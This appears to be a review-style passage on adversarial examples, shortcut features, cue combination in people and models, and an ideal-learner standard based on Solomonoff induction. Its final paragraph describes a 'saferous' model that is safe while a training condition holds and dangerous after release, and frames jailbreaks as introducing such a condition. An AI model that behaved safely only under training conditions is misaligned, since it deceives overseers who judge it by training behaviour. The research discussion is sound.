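Richardson and Weiss made a similar change to their face and digit models. They added one broad component to each class, with noise 50 times as wide as in the other components. A slight change can now move a face off its own thin patch to where the other class's broad component fits it best. The average change needed to fool the best possible classifier fell from 3.1 to 0.8 for classifying faces as smiling or not, and from 3.0 to 0.5 for telling the digit 0 from 6. A network trained on these data could therefore be fragile because it had learned the task well.

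### Fragile networks where the best classifier is robust

In the main experiment, Richardson and Weiss trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image networks at the time, on all 15 symmetric data sets, which lack the broad components. They also trained support vector machines, an older type of classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. A linear support vector machine can draw only a flat boundary, while one with a radial basis function (RBF) can draw a curved one because it compares each new image with training images by distance.

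| Task | Best possible classifier | CNN | RBF support vector machine | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 2.23 | 0.58 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 2.39 | 0.50 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 2.36 | 0.39 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 2.69 | 1.09 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 2.83 | 1.02 |

The numbers are the average changes needed to flip a correct answer. All 15 CNNs were more fragile than the best classifier, although they classified 98% to 100% of unaltered images correctly. The difference in fragility was large for faces and smaller for digits. A CNN was fragile even on a toy task in which each class consisted of noisy copies of a single face.

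Richardson and Weiss found no significant improvement in robustness when they made the CNNs wider or deeper, or increased the number of training images to one million. A shortage of images is therefore unlikely to explain the CNNs' lack of robustness, especially since the RBF machine learned a much more robust classifier from the same data.

They concluded that the training method was at fault. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, later proved that this can happen in a simplified setting. When each class contains several clusters of images, gradient descent tends to make each unit in the network learn an average of the cluster centers, even though the network could have used each cluster's own features. A small change to an image in the direction opposite to that average can then change the network's answer.

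The usual remedy is adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training set. Richardson and Weiss tried a leading version, which has a parameter that sets how much accuracy to give up for robustness. Only one setting produced a robust CNN, and that CNN was significantly less accurate than both the best classifier and the RBF machine. In principle, robustness on these data sets did not require giving up accuracy, because the best classifier has both.

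Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, and nobody knows how much of that loss is necessary. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that it lowered a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 94.1% to 87.8% and raised its accuracy on altered ones from 0.7% to 61.6%. The alterations changed each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

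### Choosing a loss that includes an adversary

The Bayes-optimal classifier makes the fewest errors on unaltered inputs. When tampering is expected, a loss that counts an answer as wrong if any allowed change to the input can make it wrong is more suitable. The adversarial Bayes classifier has the lowest average loss of this kind. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, shows how to calculate it when each input is a single measurement.

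In the example with a narrow and a wide class, suppose an adversary can shift x by up to 0.05. Moving the boundary b outward protects members of the narrow class near b − 0.05 but exposes members of the wide class near b + 0.05. At the best boundary these effects balance, so the narrow density at b − 0.05 equals the wide density at b + 0.05. Frank's formula gives a boundary of about 0.080.

| Classifier | Boundary | Errors without an adversary | Errors with shifts of up to 0.05 |
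|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary | 0.030 | 1.3% | 53.2% |
| Best against the adversary | 0.080 | 3.2% | 5.3% |

With an adversary, the first classifier is wrong more than half the time, which is worse than always answering "wide". Without an adversary, the second makes more than twice as many errors as the first. If a network learned the first boundary after training on the ordinary loss, its designers should change the loss rather than blame the algorithm. In a related view, Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as imposing a prior on the features a network learns.

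The two losses do not always conflict. Frank shows that for two equally common Gaussian classes of equal width, the boundary halfway between the means minimizes both losses if the allowed shift is at most half the distance between the means. A preference for average accuracy therefore cannot justify a fragile classifier on such data.

### Images that never occur in training

Still, the fragile CNNs made almost no errors on unaltered images, so they had almost nothing left to learn from the ordinary loss. They made errors only on images unlike any in their training sets. In the symmetric data, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.01. The average change that fooled the "smiling" CNN had a size of 0.86, which is 86 standard deviations if the change was entirely perpendicular to the thin surface of faces. No training set of realistic size would include an image that far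 from the surface.

The Bayes-optimal classifier can handle these images because it is computed from the exact formulas for both classes, while the CNN had to extrapolate. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) analyzes an extreme version of this problem, in which some possible inputs have no chance of appearing in the training data. A classifier can then match the best one on every input that could appear in training and give the worst possible answers on the others. As in the No Free Lunch theorems, even unlimited training data cannot distinguish this classifier from the best one, so which one is learned depends on the learner's inductive bias. Similarly, Nakkiran notes that for every robust feature there is a fragile one that takes the same values on all the data.

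Richardson and Weiss's experiment therefore shows that the CNNs' inductive bias was poorly suited to these distributions, and that the RBF machine's preference for giving nearby images the same label suited them better. It does not show that the CNNs made bad inferences from their training images. As with Waterbirds, that claim depends on a prior, here one that favors smooth boundaries. This prior is easier to defend than most, because pixel values differ slightly between photographs of the same object.

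### From synthetic faces to real photographs

The synthetic faces are blurry and easier to classify than real ones. The best possible classifier is almost perfect on them, while CNNs trained and tested on real photographs scored between 86% and 98% on five of the same tasks. CNNs trained on the synthetic faces scored about 5 percentage points lower on real photographs than CNNs trained on real photographs, so the two kinds of image are similar but not interchangeable. Richardson and Weiss also used only two classes at a time and networks that were small even by the standards of the time.

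The RBF machine is also an imperfect standard, since its accuracy on the synthetic data ranged from 86% to 100% and averaged 96%, compared with 99.7% for the CNNs. Neither method found a classifier both as accurate and as robust as the best possible one.

Richardson and Weiss repeated the comparison on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and the RBF machine was again more robust than the CNNs. But its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was on average 7% lower. If real photographs have the asymmetry that makes the best classifier fragile, some of that loss may be unavoidable for a robust classifier, but researchers cannot tell how much without the true distribution. The relabeling experiments are evidence that real photographs contain useful, fragile features, so a CNN trained on them may be fragile partly because of the data and partly because of how it learns.

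### Newer tests of the two causes

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind of adversarial example is. When they repeated the relabeling experiments, the scores were 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with labels that depended on the old ones. With images designed to fool only one network, following Nakkiran, the scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about chance level.

They then trained four more copies of the network from different random starting values and measured how much each alteration changed the copies' combined answer. If the answer hardly changed, they counted the altered image as a bug of the original network. If the answer changed about as much as it does between two real images of different classes, they took this as a sign that the alteration used features of the data. The table gives the share of successful alterations on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1 on their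 scale, where 1 is the typical difference between classes.

| Largest change per pixel, out of 255 | Bugs, ordinary training | Bugs, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Sharpness-aware training favors networks whose loss stays low when their weights change slightly. It removed many of the bugs, but the average change needed to manipulate the shared features stayed at about 3 levels out of 255. Adversarial training raised that average to about 13. This is good evidence that the two weaknesses are separate and that a training method can reduce one without the other.

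However, the copies all have the same design and training method. If that method led every copy to make the same mistake, this measure would count the mistake as a feature of the data. Richardson and Weiss's symmetric images provide a test, because the best classifier for them is robust. If changes that fool one CNN on those images also fool its copies, agreement between networks is poor evidence of a useful feature.

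Another result from Crawford and colleagues suggests that the data alone do not determine which features a network learns. Ilyas and colleagues had built a version of CIFAR-10 that mostly kept the features used by a robust network, and ordinary training on it produced some robustness. They took this as evidence that vulnerability is not inherent in ordinary training. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the resulting network correctly classified 42.2% of pictures with changes of up to 3 levels, but only 2.0% with changes of up to 8, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The network still learned fragile features from data meant to exclude them.

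In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that networks are fragile because they store more features than they have units. They can do this by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 60 unrelated features. An ordinary picture activates few of them, so the interference is small. A change that activates each of the 60 by 0.2 adds 60 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.6 to the signal for "dog".

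Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from a larger image classifier was only indirect. A method for separating overlapping features worked better on robust versions of the classifier, which suggests that they had less superposition.

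If they are right, the fragility could be a reasonable result of the ordinary loss. When most features are absent from most pictures, storing more of them adds little to the average loss, and only an adversary would activate so many at once. But this explanation fits Richardson and Weiss's results less well, because the wider CNNs they tried were no more robust, though they tested only a limited range of sizes.

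Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the region of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random static, adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident, and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. They argue that such a large region must pass close to every image, so a small change could move any image into it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust.

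But the size of these regions cannot be the whole explanation. In the symmetric Gaussian case, the best classifier is also confident about almost every possible image, since every image is nearer to one center than the other and the noise is small. Each class therefore takes up about half of the space and varies in every direction, yet the classifier is robust. A classifier without a "none of these" answer has to assign even static to one of its classes, so Salvatore and colleagues' result may reflect the lack of that answer more than the boundaries near real photographs.

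### People as a rival standard

People usually call an adversarial example an error because they see no change in the picture. This makes human vision the standard, but human vision can be more stable than the best classifier simply because it is less precise. In the example with a narrow and a wide class, suppose an observer's measurements have noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best boundary for this observer is about 0.125, which gives 94.3% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for an observer with exact measurements. Shifting members of the narrow class by 0.05 fools the noisy observer only about 9% of the time but always fools the exact one, even though both make the best use of the information they have.

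Adversarial alterations can also influence human perception, though far less than they influence networks. Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second. Alterations that fooled many different networks also influenced people's answers. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, asked people questions such as which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, when neither contained one. People chose the picture altered toward "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. Because they had to choose one of the pictures, this slight preference does not mean that anyone mistook the picture for a cat.

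In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people strange pictures and asked them to pick, from a choice of labels, the one a machine had given. People picked the right label more often than chance. This suggests that people can see some of the patterns that networks respond to. It does not show that the patterns fool people, because they were guessing a machine's answer rather than giving their own.

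*Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs* (Gaziv and colleagues, 2023) reports larger effects. Small image changes designed for standard networks hardly affected what people saw, but changes of the same size designed with adversarially trained networks strongly disrupted it. Some of people's apparent stability may therefore come from testing them with changes designed for a different system. Similarly, the failure of Nakkiran's images to fool a second network did not make that network robust.

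Robust networks may thus be a better guide to human vision than standard ones, but people are not perfectly stable either. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, gave people a small test using altered CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimated that people's accuracy on such pictures would level off near 90%, and predicted the same limit for networks, which then scored just over 70%. People fell short of 100% because some alterations had changed the picture so much that it no longer fitted its original label, so a classifier that changes its answer on those pictures may be right.

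## How much weight a shortcut feature deserves

A shortcut feature predicts the label in training but is not what the designer meant the model to use. A classifier that recognizes elephants by their wrinkled skin will usually be right but might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant, as Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Wrinkled skin is evidence of an elephant, so a good classifier should give it some weight, and vision science has a standard way to calculate how much.

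### Combining two cues

Suppose an observer has two independent measurements of the same length, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. If the observer gives the first a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate is

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4.

The variance of the combined estimate is lowest when w, the weight on the more reliable source of evidence, or cue, is 0.8. As with the temperature reports in Weiss and Adelson's example, each cue gets a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance. The inverses here are 1 and 1/4, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate then has a variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the better cue alone. Equal weights would give a variance of 1.25, so the observer would do better to ignore the poorer cue.

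Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, tested this rule with sight and touch. Four people judged the height of a virtual bar that they could see through stereo glasses, feel between finger and thumb, or both. With touch alone, they could reliably detect differences of about 8.5% of the bar's height. With sight alone, this threshold was 4% for a clear picture and 20% for the noisiest one. From these thresholds, the rule predicts a weight on sight of 0.82 when the picture is clear and 0.15 when it is noisiest.

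Ernst and Banks then made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimeters, around an average of 55 millimeters, and none of the participants noticed the conflict. The weights they gave to sight and touch were close to those predicted from the trials with one sense. The noise changed randomly from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the second that each bar was present.

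Average answers alone can't show that people combine the cues on each trial. An observer who used only the better cue on 80% of trials and only the worse one on the rest would give the same average answers as one who combined them. But if the cues have standard deviations of 1 and 2, switching gives a variance of at least 1.6, while combining gives 0.8. Ernst and Banks therefore also measured precision, and found that people using both senses were about as precise as the combining rule predicts.

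### The texture-shape dispute

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people and image classifiers rely on shape or texture when the two conflict. The 1,280 test images were pictures of objects repainted with the surface patterns of other objects, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw an image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Networks trained on ImageNet chose it much less often: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

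This became one of the best-known differences between networks and people, but it does not show that the networks made an error. Suppose two classes are equally common, texture identifies the correct class 90% of the time and shape 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds in favor of texture are 0.9/0.1 to 0.85/0.15, or about 9 to 5.7, so texture is right 61% of the time. Although texture is only slightly more reliable, the best classifier would follow it in every conflict and score 0% for shape on a test like this one.

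The same study gives some idea of how reliable each cue is in ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right class among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time. With 33-by-33 patches it scored 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Local patterns are thus very informative, but shape is informative too. Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the texture of each photograph with the style of a random painting, and it scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Neither comparison isolates one cue, because small patches contain pieces of outlines and the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet was tested on unfamiliar textures.

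Training on Stylized-ImageNet also raised the share of shape choices in the conflict test from 22% to 81%. An ideal learner would also switch from texture to shape if texture stopped predicting the label. However, there is weak evidence that ordinary training leaves useful shape information unused. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1% to 76.7%. The extra variety in the training images might also explain this small gain.

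### Later tests of texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticizes how the conflict images were made. The transferred textures included colors and pieces of outlines, and they covered the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking icons that showed the shapes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

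Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They cut photographs into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed color by converting the pictures to gray. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and models kept.

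| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, was the closest to people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape. But the treatments were not equally strong. By their own measures, shuffling into a 6-by-6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while the filter left about half of the texture. Comparing people and models under one treatment is therefore safer than comparing treatments.

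The ResNet-50 architecture relied most on local shape in everyday photographs. Color mattered more in medical images, and texture mattered more in aerial images, where many classes, such as fields and residential areas, are themselves patterns. This is roughly what we would expect if networks learn to use whatever features predict the label.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports another problem with the original conflict images, which often fail to show both cues clearly. Standard networks choosing among all their classes named the shape's class 4% of the time and the texture's class 21% of the time. Kim and colleagues made new images that show one cue at a time, and on these the figures were 46% and 63%. On a scale of texture preference where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50 scored 0.77 with the old images and 0.49 with the new ones. OpenCLIP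 and DINOv2, which learned from much larger collections of images, preferred shape.

This test measures how well a network can use each cue by itself, so it doesn't show which cue the network would follow if the two conflicted. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses a newer set of conflict images and still finds that standard vision networks favor texture. It also finds that language guidance during training shifts them toward shape. None of these studies calculates how much weight texture deserves.

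### Predictive value and ease of extraction

To find out whether a network gives a feature too much weight, researchers need data for which they know the right weight. Hermann and colleagues generated such data with two classes and two features, called the core and the shortcut. Each feature is a number drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, centered on μ in one class and −μ in the other. A feature's predictivity is how often its sign alone gives the right class, and it depends only on μ. The core feature was right 90% of the time, which requires a μ of 1.28. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04.

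They set the features' availability, or ease of extraction, separately, by multiplying each feature by an amplification factor before mixing the two into an input of 100 numbers. Amplifying the shortcut 64 times as much as the core feature makes it much more prominent in the input, but no better at predicting the label.

The optimal classifier for these data adds the two features with fixed weights. Because the noise in the features had a correlation of 0.6, the best weights are proportional to

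shortcut: μₛ − 0.6μ꜀
core: μ꜀ − 0.6μₛ

where μₛ belongs to the shortcut and μ꜀ to the core feature. With the values above, these are 0.27 and 0.66, so the core feature deserves about 2.5 times as much weight. The optimal classifier is right 90.7% of the time, only slightly more often than the core feature alone. A shortcut that is right 78% of the time would deserve no weight at all, because it adds no information about the class to someone who already knows the core feature's value.

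Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples, then tested them on 900 points that evenly covered combinations of the shortcut and core features. They measured how closely each network's answers followed the shortcut rather than the core feature, and did the same for the optimal classifier. The difference between the two results is the network's shortcut bias, which is zero if the network relies on the shortcut as much as the optimal classifier does.

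When the features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. They preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, provided it was available enough. This bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear networks, which were nearly unbiased. It also grew when Hermann and colleagues made the core feature harder to extract by passing it through more layers of a random network.

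The effect also appeared in simple images where the color of a circle was the shortcut and the color of a square was the core feature. ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle's color when the circle was larger than the square, even if that color predicted the label less accurately. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than objects do, which may help explain why networks rely on them.

Hermann and colleagues also analyzed very wide networks with one hidden layer. They proved that amplification causes no bias if the network is linear. With ReLU, a common nonlinear unit, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. In the example, this would be the shortcut once its amplification is more than 1.24 times the core feature's. The proof for nonlinear networks assumes little noise and approximates the network's behavior with a simpler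 formula, so it is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

Finally, they trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds pictures in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much more than the optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the birds, or removing patches or color from the background, raised accuracy on these pictures. This is good evidence that the network gave the background more weight than its predictive value justified. However, a network still learning to recognize birds from a limited number of pictures has some reason to rely on the background more than one that can already recognize them.

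### Earned weight and extra weight

These experiments make it possible to divide a shortcut's weight into the part that is rational for the training distribution and the excess. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the rational weight for the poorer cue is 0.2, so a learner that gave it 0.5 would be adding an extra 0.3. Any excess due to ease of extraction comes from the learner.

Both parts can cause errors if the shortcut stops predicting the label after training. The extra part also worsens performance on the training distribution, where it raises the variance in this example from 0.8 to 1.25.

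A preference for prominent features may still be a sensible prior. Suppose a sensor adds independent noise of width 1 to each feature after amplification. The accuracy of an unamplified core feature would fall from 90% to 82%, while that of a shortcut amplified by a factor of 64 would stay at 85%, so the shortcut would become the better cue. Hermann and colleagues' data had no such noise, so the preference was wrong there, but it might suit learners whose inputs come from noisy instruments.

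### Conflicts between text and images

Vision-language models also have to weigh cues when a passage and a picture disagree. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the strength of the evidence from any extra weight on one source. They measured how strongly each of four models favored one answer over another with only the text, with only the image, with neither and with both. On a log-odds scale, their formula is

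combined preference = prior + a × text evidence + b × image evidence.

The weights a and b would both equal 1 for an observer that treated the two sources as independent and trusted its own reading of each. Barua and colleagues fitted these weights to cases where at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict new cases where both were degraded. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences.

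One of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, gave text only 0.675 times as much weight as images in questions about real-world scenes. But the evidence it drew from the text was on average 2.88 times as strong, so the text had almost twice as much influence on its answers. Someone who counted only the answers might have concluded that the model was biased toward text. However, the formula accepts each model's own reading of the evidence, so it would not detect a model that was too confident about everything it read.

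*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) applies Ernst and Banks's method to six vision-language models. The models estimated a marker's position from a blurred picture and a sentence giving a range. All six gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable, but their weights changed only 0.11 to 0.82 times as much as the ideal observer's. Between 39% and 78% of the answers exactly matched the midpoint of the range in the sentence. The models therefore often copied the text instead of combining the cues, which would not have been clear from the average weights alone.

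A capable model can also combine cues poorly. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025), GPT-5 Mini estimated distances in a maze almost perfectly from a written description. When it also had a picture, which it read much less accurately, it gave the picture too much weight.

The cue-combination rule does not clearly determine how to weight two cues that both predict perfectly in training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports such a case in a model that controls a simulated robot. The model could already follow written instructions. In further training, each picture included a colored square that also identified the task. When the square and the instruction later disagreed, the model followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a model that had never seen the square. According to the paper, the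 instructions already fitted the data, so the model did not need to learn the square. Ease of extraction thus depends on what a model has learned before. Ignoring the square was not a bad inference, since the training data gave no reason to prefer it to the instruction.

### Allowing for limited computation

Unlike an ideal observer, a real learner has limited time, memory and training data. One could therefore defend the extra weight as resource-rational, meaning that it helps the learner perform as well as possible within those limits. Suppose a core feature is right 90% of the time and a shortcut is right 85% of the time. Using the core feature instead of the shortcut prevents five errors in every 100 cases. If the resources needed to extract the core feature are worth more than preventing those errors, the learner should use the shortcut alone.

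Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learners. That would make sense if all learners have to work with limited resources, but shortcut learning could be widespread and still be a poor strategy.

A related argument is based on simplicity. Aaronson and colleagues prove that rules that depend on few features can be learned from fewer training examples. If a rule uses k of n possible features, the number of examples needed to find out which ones matter grows only as k × log n. This is a good reason for a learner with little data to use few features, but not a reason to prefer the easy ones. A rule that uses only the background is as simple, in this sense, as one that uses only the bird. Their guarantee for new data also applies only if the features the rule uses are distributed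 roughly as they were in training, which may not be true of a shortcut.

Saving computation does not easily explain Hermann and colleagues' results. The optimal rule for their artificial data is linear, so a linear network can apply it with little computation, and such networks were nearly unbiased. Deeper networks could do more computation, yet they were more biased. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues' networks could already tell the birds apart, so relying on the background saved no computation in classifying a picture.

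The defense may still apply when training resources are limited, because gradient descent learns prominent features first. To test it, researchers would have to specify the limited resource, such as the number of training steps, and calculate or search for the most accurate classifier that any learner could produce within that limit. The extra weight would be resource-rational if this classifier relied on the shortcut as much as the network did, but not if another learner gave the shortcut less weight and was more accurate within the same limit.

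Researchers could also vary the training time and the penalty for errors. A learner that relies on a shortcut to save training time should rely on it less when either increases. Another test is to rescale the inputs so that both features are equally prominent. This takes very little computation for Hermann and colleagues' artificial data, so if it removed most of the bias, the computation needed to extract the core feature could not have justified the extra weight on the shortcut.

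## What an ideal learner would conclude from the same training data

The Bayes-optimal classifier is computed from the true distribution of the data, but a network has only its training examples. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a learner has seen three tosses, two of them tails. The best possible rule is to guess heads every time. But a learner that started with no information about the coin's bias should guess tails, so that guess shouldn't be counted as a bad inference.

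The Bayes-optimal classifier can also be too lenient a standard. When every training background matches its bird, classifying by the bird and classifying by the background are both optimal on the training distribution, even though they give different answers for a mallard in a forest. To judge a network's answer there, researchers need to calculate what an ideal learner would conclude if it started from a stated prior over hypotheses and updated correctly on the network's training data.

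### Averaging over hypotheses

An ideal learner's prediction for a new input is called the posterior predictive distribution. It is an average of what all the hypotheses predict, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, h) × P(h | D).

Here D is the training data, x is the new input, y is a possible answer, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h.

The earlier learner starts with a prior of 20% for the bird rule and 80% for the background rule. If the background matches the bird in every training picture, the posterior stays at 20% and 80% however many pictures the learner sees. The predictive probability of "water bird" for the mallard in the forest is then 20%, so the ideal learner answers "land bird" and misgeneralizes without making any mistake in reasoning.

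Averaging over hypotheses can give a different answer from picking the most probable one. If one hypothesis has a posterior of 40% and predicts "land bird", while two others have 30% each and predict "water bird", the ideal learner answers "water bird". An ordinary trained network has a single setting of its weights, so its answer could differ from the ideal learner's even if training had found the most probable hypothesis.

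The 80% in this example is invented, and a different number could have reversed the answer. Judging a real network requires a prior that is easier to defend.

### A prior over all programs

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a standard based on Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. The hypotheses in Solomonoff induction are all the programs a computer could run, and shorter programs have higher prior probabilities.

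The data must be a sequence of bits, which can encode any set of pictures and labels. If a program's bits are chosen by tossing a coin, any particular opening of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. The probability of a data sequence is then the probability that a random program's output begins with it. To find the probability that the next bit is 1, the learner takes the probability of the sequence so far followed by a 1 and divides it by the probability of the sequence so far.

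Log loss measures how well the mixture of programs predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what actually happened. In base 2, an outcome given a probability of 50% adds 1 bit of loss, and one given 25% adds 2. If a program has weight w, the mixture gives any data at least w times the probability that the program gives them, so the mixture's total loss exceeds the program's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a 10-bit program, the extra loss is at most 10 bits in total, even if the data run to millions of bits.

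This prior favors f(x) = x, the natural answer to the earlier puzzle with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. A short program can settle on that answer after the first observation. A program that singled out the cubic alternative before seeing all three observations would have to be longer, because it would need to contain equivalent information.

### The information vantage point

The length of a description depends on what its recipient already has. Someone without a copy of *Hamlet* needs the full text, someone with an internet connection needs only a short command to download it, and someone who has memorized the play needs only its title. Ebtekar and colleagues call the information a learner already has its "information vantage point" and represent it as a store, q, that every program can read. A program that uses something in q has to include only directions for finding it.

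The standard therefore changes with the contents of q, which might include common computing tools for an untrained network, and also the earlier data or the resulting weights for a network with earlier training. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues used had already been trained on other photographs, so a fair comparison would give the ideal learner those photographs too. People who find the bird pictures easy have spent their lives seeing animals against changing backgrounds, and an ideal learner without that experience might do worse than they do.

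It also matters whether the earlier data belong to the same task. If an ideal learner has seen a long run of 0s and the sequence continues, the probability it gives to a 1 falls toward zero as the run grows. If the run is only reference material for a new sequence, the probability of a 1 stays above a fixed minimum. Researchers who apply this standard to a network trained in two stages have to decide whether the second stage continues the first or starts a new sequence.

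### Why a rival needs extra information

The main theorem compares this ideal learner with any rival predictor, on any data:

ideal learner's loss − rival's loss ≤ I + constant.

I is the number of bits by which the ideal learner's loss would fall if the rival's code were added to q. The constant depends only on the choice of reference computer, and a suitable choice keeps it small.

An ideal learner that had the rival's code could run it, so its loss would be at most a constant above the rival's. By definition, taking that code away raises the ideal learner's loss by I. Without the code, its loss is therefore at most I plus a constant above the rival's.

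For example, the ideal learner's loss on 1,000 fair coin tosses is about 1,000 bits. A rival predictor with the outcomes written into its code has zero loss, but that code contains 1,000 bits of information about the data. Putting a million random digits in the code would not help, because they are unrelated to the tosses. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program with access to q, even one that uses randomness, cannot be expected to produce code with much extra information about the data. An engineer who has only q therefore has no reliable way to build a much better predictor.

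However, the theorem applies to a learner that sees the correct answer after each prediction. Suppose the earlier learner, which gives the bird rule a probability of 20%, is tested on 1,000 mismatched pictures. If it sees the correct label after each guess, its log loss is 2.3 bits on the first picture, whose label refutes the background rule, and zero on the other 999. If it never sees the labels, its loss is 2.3 bits on every picture and it gets all 1,000 wrong. A classifier in use rarely receives the correct labels, so the theorem does not limit how many errors even an ideal learner would make after a distribution shift.

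### A test for surprising generalizations

Ebtekar and colleagues use the waterbird problem to show how the standard could distinguish bad algorithms from inadequate data. If the ideal learner avoids the classifier's mistake, better general-purpose algorithms may be possible. If it makes the same mistake, the algorithm is not the problem. Researchers should then find out which assumptions or additional data lead people to the better answer, and give the model that information.

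In the ordinary Waterbirds training set, a program that classifies by background also has to specify which 240 of the 4,795 pictures are exceptions, which takes roughly 1,370 bits. A program that classifies by bird has no exceptions, so it has the higher posterior unless recognizing the birds takes at least 1,370 more bits of code than recognizing the backgrounds. With a large collection of photographs and existing image software in q, the difference could well be smaller. If q contained less, describing what a water bird looks like might take many more bits, and the ideal learner would classify by background.

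Some ambiguities remain even when training data are plentiful. In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle about the invented word "grue", which, as Aaronson and colleagues define it, means green until January 1, 2030, and blue from then on. Every green emerald seen so far is as good evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green. Ebtekar and colleagues construct a similar word for AI safety. Let E be some condition that holds throughout training but not after release, and let "saferous" mean safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. A model trained on safe responses is then also trained on saferous ones. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that most jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, can be seen as introducing such a condition.

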